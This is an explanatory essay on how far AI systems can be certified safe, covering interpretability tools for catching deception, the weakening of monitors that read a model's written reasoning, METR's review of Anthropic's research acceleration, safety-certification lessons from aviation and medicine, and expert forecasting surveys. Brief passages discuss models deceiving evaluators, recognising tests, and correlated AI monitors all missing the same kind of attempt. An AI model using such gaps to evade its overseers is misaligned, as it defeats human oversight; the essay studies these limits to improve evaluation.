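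Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on that goal, breaking models down into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team wants to catch misbehaviour in current models and find its causes, including in that year's hacking incidents.

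The change is also a response to a weakness in the other evidence. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo's fourth claim may therefore become harder to defend with each generation of models, unless tools that read a model's internal activity improve. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

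*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems. Two of the strongest groups in the field no longer prioritize complete understanding, so regulators should not plan on having it soon.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that many researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a view based on one famous neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. He attributes such mixed neurons to ordinary flaws in the design of older networks and in the tools for studying them. With better designs, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret, where earlier researchers found almost none.

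He presents this as a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, which offers interpretability tools. Even if he is right, understanding each neuron would not be the same as understanding the model, just as mathematicians can read any line of the Yang–Mills code but do not claim to follow the whole proof.

For now, evidence from inside a model has much the same limits as red-teaming. A clear sign of deception is a good reason to refuse a certificate, but finding no sign is weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive unless researchers have shown that their tool would have detected deception. The tools might also improve ordinary tests by letting researchers exclude trials in which the model's internal activity showed that it had recognised the test.

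### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The problem of access is clearest in METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, an unusually deep outside examination of a leading developer. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from using AI to do the research. It was not certifying a model. The assessment matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards, and Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration.

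METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the data it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but their agreed scope excluded the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

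METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

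METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more data. It also said the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

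Employees' estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster.

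The figures of 12 and 2 could both be roughly right, though. If half the time a research result takes without AI is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half is waiting for experiments that AI doesn't speed up, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that much of that material had several plausible interpretations and that there was some disagreement within METR's team.

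Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The safety argument is plausible, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted evidence that argument applies to.

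A report can be checked without being published. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and say whether it reached the same estimate, or a regulator could read the full version. The blogger thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Until something like this happens, the public, like Hardwig's layperson, has good reasons to trust METR's people but cannot see their evidence.

METR used its access to contradict Anthropic. It reviewed public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July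 models was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The two organisations could look at much the same data and still disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed. This is partly because the evidence is uncertain, but a threshold that experts can't apply consistently is also a poor standard for a certificate.

### What aircraft and medicines can teach

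Certifying AI looks less hopeless because regulators have certified dangerous products for decades, using methods that vary by product. For airliners, they expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/*n*, showing this with tests alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

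Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into smaller failures that they can test. If a crash requires three independent components to fail in the same hour, and each fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash is one in a billion per hour. Engineers can repeatedly test a component for 1,000 hours. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach in nuclear power to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated the probability of a severe accident by adding up the probabilities of chains of smaller failures.

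Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, explain why the method fits AI poorly. It assumes that engineers can list the ways a machine may fail, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and experts do not agree on what it means.

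Another problem is that safeguards may not fail independently. A developer might have three safeguards against a dangerous action, each of which misses one attempt in 100. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets through. But if all three are AI monitors with similar training, they may all miss the same kind of attempt. If that kind makes up one attempt in 1,000, then at least one attempt in 1,000 gets through, which is at least 1,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

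The same sort of mistake has happened in aviation. The US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a fault within seconds. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. But because the certificate covered a specific design, regulators knew exactly which aircraft to ground. The US regulator let them fly again in November 2020, only after Boeing had changed the program.

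Medicine is the closer comparison, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a human body. Regulators therefore rely on trials, and they approve a drug for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. They also expect to miss rare harms. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection in infants, left the American market in 1999, about a year after its approval, because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. The makers of the next two vaccines of this type each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. About half received the vaccine, which is close to the 30,000 in the table above. The rest served as a comparison, since some infants develop the obstruction without the vaccine.

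The trials worked because a vaccine has the same effect in a trial as in an ordinary clinic. A drug also stays the same for years after approval, while an AI company may replace its model several times in a year. People aren't usually trying to make a drug fail, whereas hackers will look for whatever the testers of an AI system missed. Regulators can still keep collecting evidence after approval, as they do in medicine. The EU can approve an urgently needed medicine on incomplete evidence for only a year, and the company has to supply the missing studies.

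### The case for limited, dated certificates

Critics can reasonably say that a certificate would do harm if people read "met this standard in March" as "safe". A developer might also tune its model to the certificate's tests, and if the examination is slow, the model might no longer matter by the time it ends. Anthropic, for example, finished training two further internal models around the time METR was examining its data.

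Hospitals and governments will use AI systems whether or not anyone certifies them. Without certificates, they will mostly rely on developers' statements about their own products. Those statements have the same weaknesses as certificates, and nobody outside the developer checks them.

A modest test can also screen out many bad systems, even though it can't prove that any system is good. Suppose 20% of the models a regulator receives have a fault that makes them fail once in 100 uses, and the rest hardly ever fail. A faulty model has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. If the regulator certifies only models that pass all 300, about 1% of the certified models will be faulty instead of 20%. Three hundred trials are far too few to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but they would still be useful to a hospital.

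An expiry date partly addresses the problem that models change. To keep its certificate, a developer has to return for another examination, where the examiner can consider evidence from real use since the last one. Testers can also concentrate on what has changed, if the certificate defines its scope as carefully as Anthropic's sabotage claim did. Concentrating on the changes would not help much if a small change in training could alter a model's behaviour everywhere, so a new model should be examined from the beginning.

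Precise certificates are also useful because they can turn out to be wrong. If an evaluator certifies that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 drafts and a hospital then finds 12 in 4,000, either the evaluator was mistaken or the hospital's messages differ from the ones in the test. If the evaluator had only certified the system as "safe", no such finding could count against the certificate. After 50 precise certificates, a regulator would know which evaluators' claims had proved accurate. Evaluators would begin to build track records, which Goldman considers the best evidence of expertise and which the field hardly has.

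Regulators could begin with narrow uses where mistakes come to light quickly, such as drafting replies to patients. For a general-purpose agent with access to the internet, an honest certificate would list the dangerous behaviours that testers looked for, how hard they tried to provoke them, and what they were not allowed to see. A government could reasonably decide that such a certificate was not enough to permit the agent's release.

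## What expert surveys and forecasts are worth

Nobody can test an AI system that has not been built, so panels assessing future systems usually ask experts what they expect and pool the answers. These forecasts have a mixed record even a year or two ahead, and those for the middle of the century mostly show how unsure the experts are.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock collected testable predictions from experts and compared them with what happened. According to Harford's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock later found a few people who did much better and called them *superforecasters*.

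### How the wording changes the answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023 they got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about every *occupation*, and the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The second date is 69 years later than the first, although it should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks.

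The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give machines a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task, and their pooled 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their pooled 50% date was 34 years away.

The answers on extinction have a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents judged the chance that *people's inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same thing, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together.

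Grace and colleagues accept that these effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also found that the framing changed the answers. Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers is much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what AI will do. More than half put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more, whichever question they were asked, so the field does not dismiss the danger, unless worried researchers were much more likely to reply.

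### Forecasts checked against events

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

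| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters and specialists overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not slow to expect change in general. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.

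Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust, but people who forecast the short run well were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe than people who forecast it badly. A government therefore can't use forecasters' accuracy about 2024 to decide whether to trust an optimist or a pessimist about 2100.

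Progress in mathematics has also outpaced the larger survey's forecast. Its respondents expected AI to have an even chance of being able to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came after three. If the chance were the same every year, a median of 27 years would imply about a 7% chance of success that soon. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). In a post quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that a week before the proof, forecasters had still expected it in 2035.

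Rapid progress in mathematics accounts for most of these misses, so they are less independent than they look. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, the misses are weak evidence that the survey's other dates are too late.

### The newest panels

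The institute has since set up a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer questions every month, give their reasons in writing, and on many questions provide a range as well as a best guess. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Across the questions with ranges, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which the median shows.

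LEAP has had trouble with wording too. It presented three scenarios for 2030 and first reported that experts gave "rapid" progress a 23% chance. But the question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. If everyone were certain that 23% would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% even though nobody thought the panel as a whole might choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after critics objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. One critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, adds that respondents could not answer "none of these".

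In spring 2026 the panel forecast whether and when there would be *artificial general intelligence*, which it defined as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

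Another question in the same survey is easier to check. On 20 April the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts also expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If the length keeps doubling every four to seven months, as in the trend the UN Panel cites, models will reach eight hours in 2027. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but people who departed from the trend in the 2022 tournament were not usually more accurate as a result.

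### AI systems as forecasters

Governments could also use forecasts from AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus. This is effectively a tie, since two equally good teams would usually differ by more. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the spring round, Metaculus (2026) used the AI systems that finished in the top ten of the leaderboard, which slightly overstates their skill because some of them will have finished there by luck.

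AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the site's open contest in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Parity with superforecasters may be a lower standard than it sounds. According to *The copier line*, a critique of that result, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably beat it.

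Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen within months. A minister wants to know what will happen if the government restricts a model, compared with if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AI systems the institute tested about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

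### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Psychologists used to disagree about whether experts' intuition is any good. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they largely agreed. An intuition deserves trust if the situation is regular enough to predict and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities, which usually takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s.

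Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead come fairly close to meeting both conditions, because scores tend to follow trends and forecasters soon learn how they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked the forecasts of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on a cybersecurity benchmark, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%. They had less data to extrapolate from on revenue, and their forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion.

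Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive meet neither condition. It has never happened, so nobody has practised predicting it, and someone who says 2050 may wait 24 years for feedback. Extinction forecasts are even harder to learn from, because nobody who wrongly ruled it out would be alive to learn of the error. Researchers' knowledge of how models work is still relevant to these questions, but they should present it as arguments that others can examine, since a famous computer scientist's hunch about 2050 deserves little more weight than anyone else's.

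### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

If some experts are better calibrated than others, a panel could give them more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and risk analysts have since used it for dangers such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It works as follows:

1. The organisers choose perhaps 20 *seed questions* from the field, to which they know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
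2. For each one, every expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, 50% that it is below the middle one, and 95% that it is below the high one.
3. The organisers calculate a calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
4. They multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and use the product as the expert's weight on the real questions. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight at all.

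With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall below an expert's low figure about once, between the low and middle figures about nine times, between the middle and high figures about nine times, and above the high figure about once. An expert whose counts, from the lowest interval to the highest, are 1, 8, 9 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.83. An overconfident colleague whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. Even if his ranges are narrow enough to triple his information score, he gets about a two-thousandth of the first expert's weight.

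The Metaculus results give some support for selecting forecasters. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, while the best ten almost matched them.

It is hard to find seed questions that resemble the real ones. In the 2022 tournament, AI questions would have favoured the specialists and climate questions the superforecasters, so the choice of seed questions would largely have determined which group came out ahead. The method therefore suits forecasts a few years ahead much better than forecasts about 2100. The UN Panel reports every year, so its members could each answer 20 such questions in one report and publish their scores in the next.

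### Why 40 experts may count as three

Goldman argued that the number of experts matters less than their independence. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same models, so a forecast from 2,778 of them may not be much more reliable than one from 40.

Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The error in the average of *n* experts then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent experts would achieve the same accuracy with a smaller number of people:

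effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 40 experts and *r* = 0.3, the effective number is 40/12.7, or about three. Adding more experts with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At this correlation, LEAP's 339 experts would count as about 3.3 independent experts, and so would the 2,778 researchers.

Consulting different kinds of experts helps much more. Two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, would count as about 4.5 independent people, which is more than the group of 40 does. But a variety of job titles may not be enough. LEAP found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. They might agree because they are right or because they rely on the same evidence.

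Nobody knows the true *r*, the correlation between experts' errors, for forecasts about 2050, because the errors aren't known yet. It can be high even when experts disagree widely, because a group whose guesses run from 2040 to 2100 is still wrong in the same direction if the answer is 2030. A survey's margin of error doesn't measure this correlation. Grace and colleagues had a narrower margin in 2023 than in 2022, and they explain that the larger sample let them estimate the average researcher's belief more precisely, but the predictions hadn't converged.

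### Is a weak forecast better than none?

Grace and colleagues defend their survey by arguing that everyone has to rely on educated guesses about the future, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make them. This seems right. A government that declines to guess, and so makes no preparations, is acting as if the danger were negligible without ever having to justify that estimate.

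But a confident wrong forecast can be worse than no forecast. One common score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the specialists scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. *Calibrated* forecasters, whose 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time, do at least as well over many questions as someone who always says 50%, and usually better. So the defence works only for forecasters who are honest about how little they know. Panels can encourage this honesty by asking each question in two wordings, publishing both answers, and showing the whole spread of opinion.

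Governments can plan with even rough probabilities in ways they can't if they are told only that experts disagree. LEAP's median expert gave general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance of arrival by 2039. A ministry reforming pensions or schools could use that figure even if the true one were 10% or 40%. Harford also cites research by Tetlock and others showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation, a benefit governments would lose if they left the forecasting to machines.

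Forecasts can also show which facts a decision depends on. LEAP asked experts how likely AI is, by 2100, to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Nobody can check either number, but a government that would accept strict limits on AI at any risk above 5% would accept them in the rapid case and not in the slow one. It therefore has good reason to pay for measurements of how fast AI is improving now.
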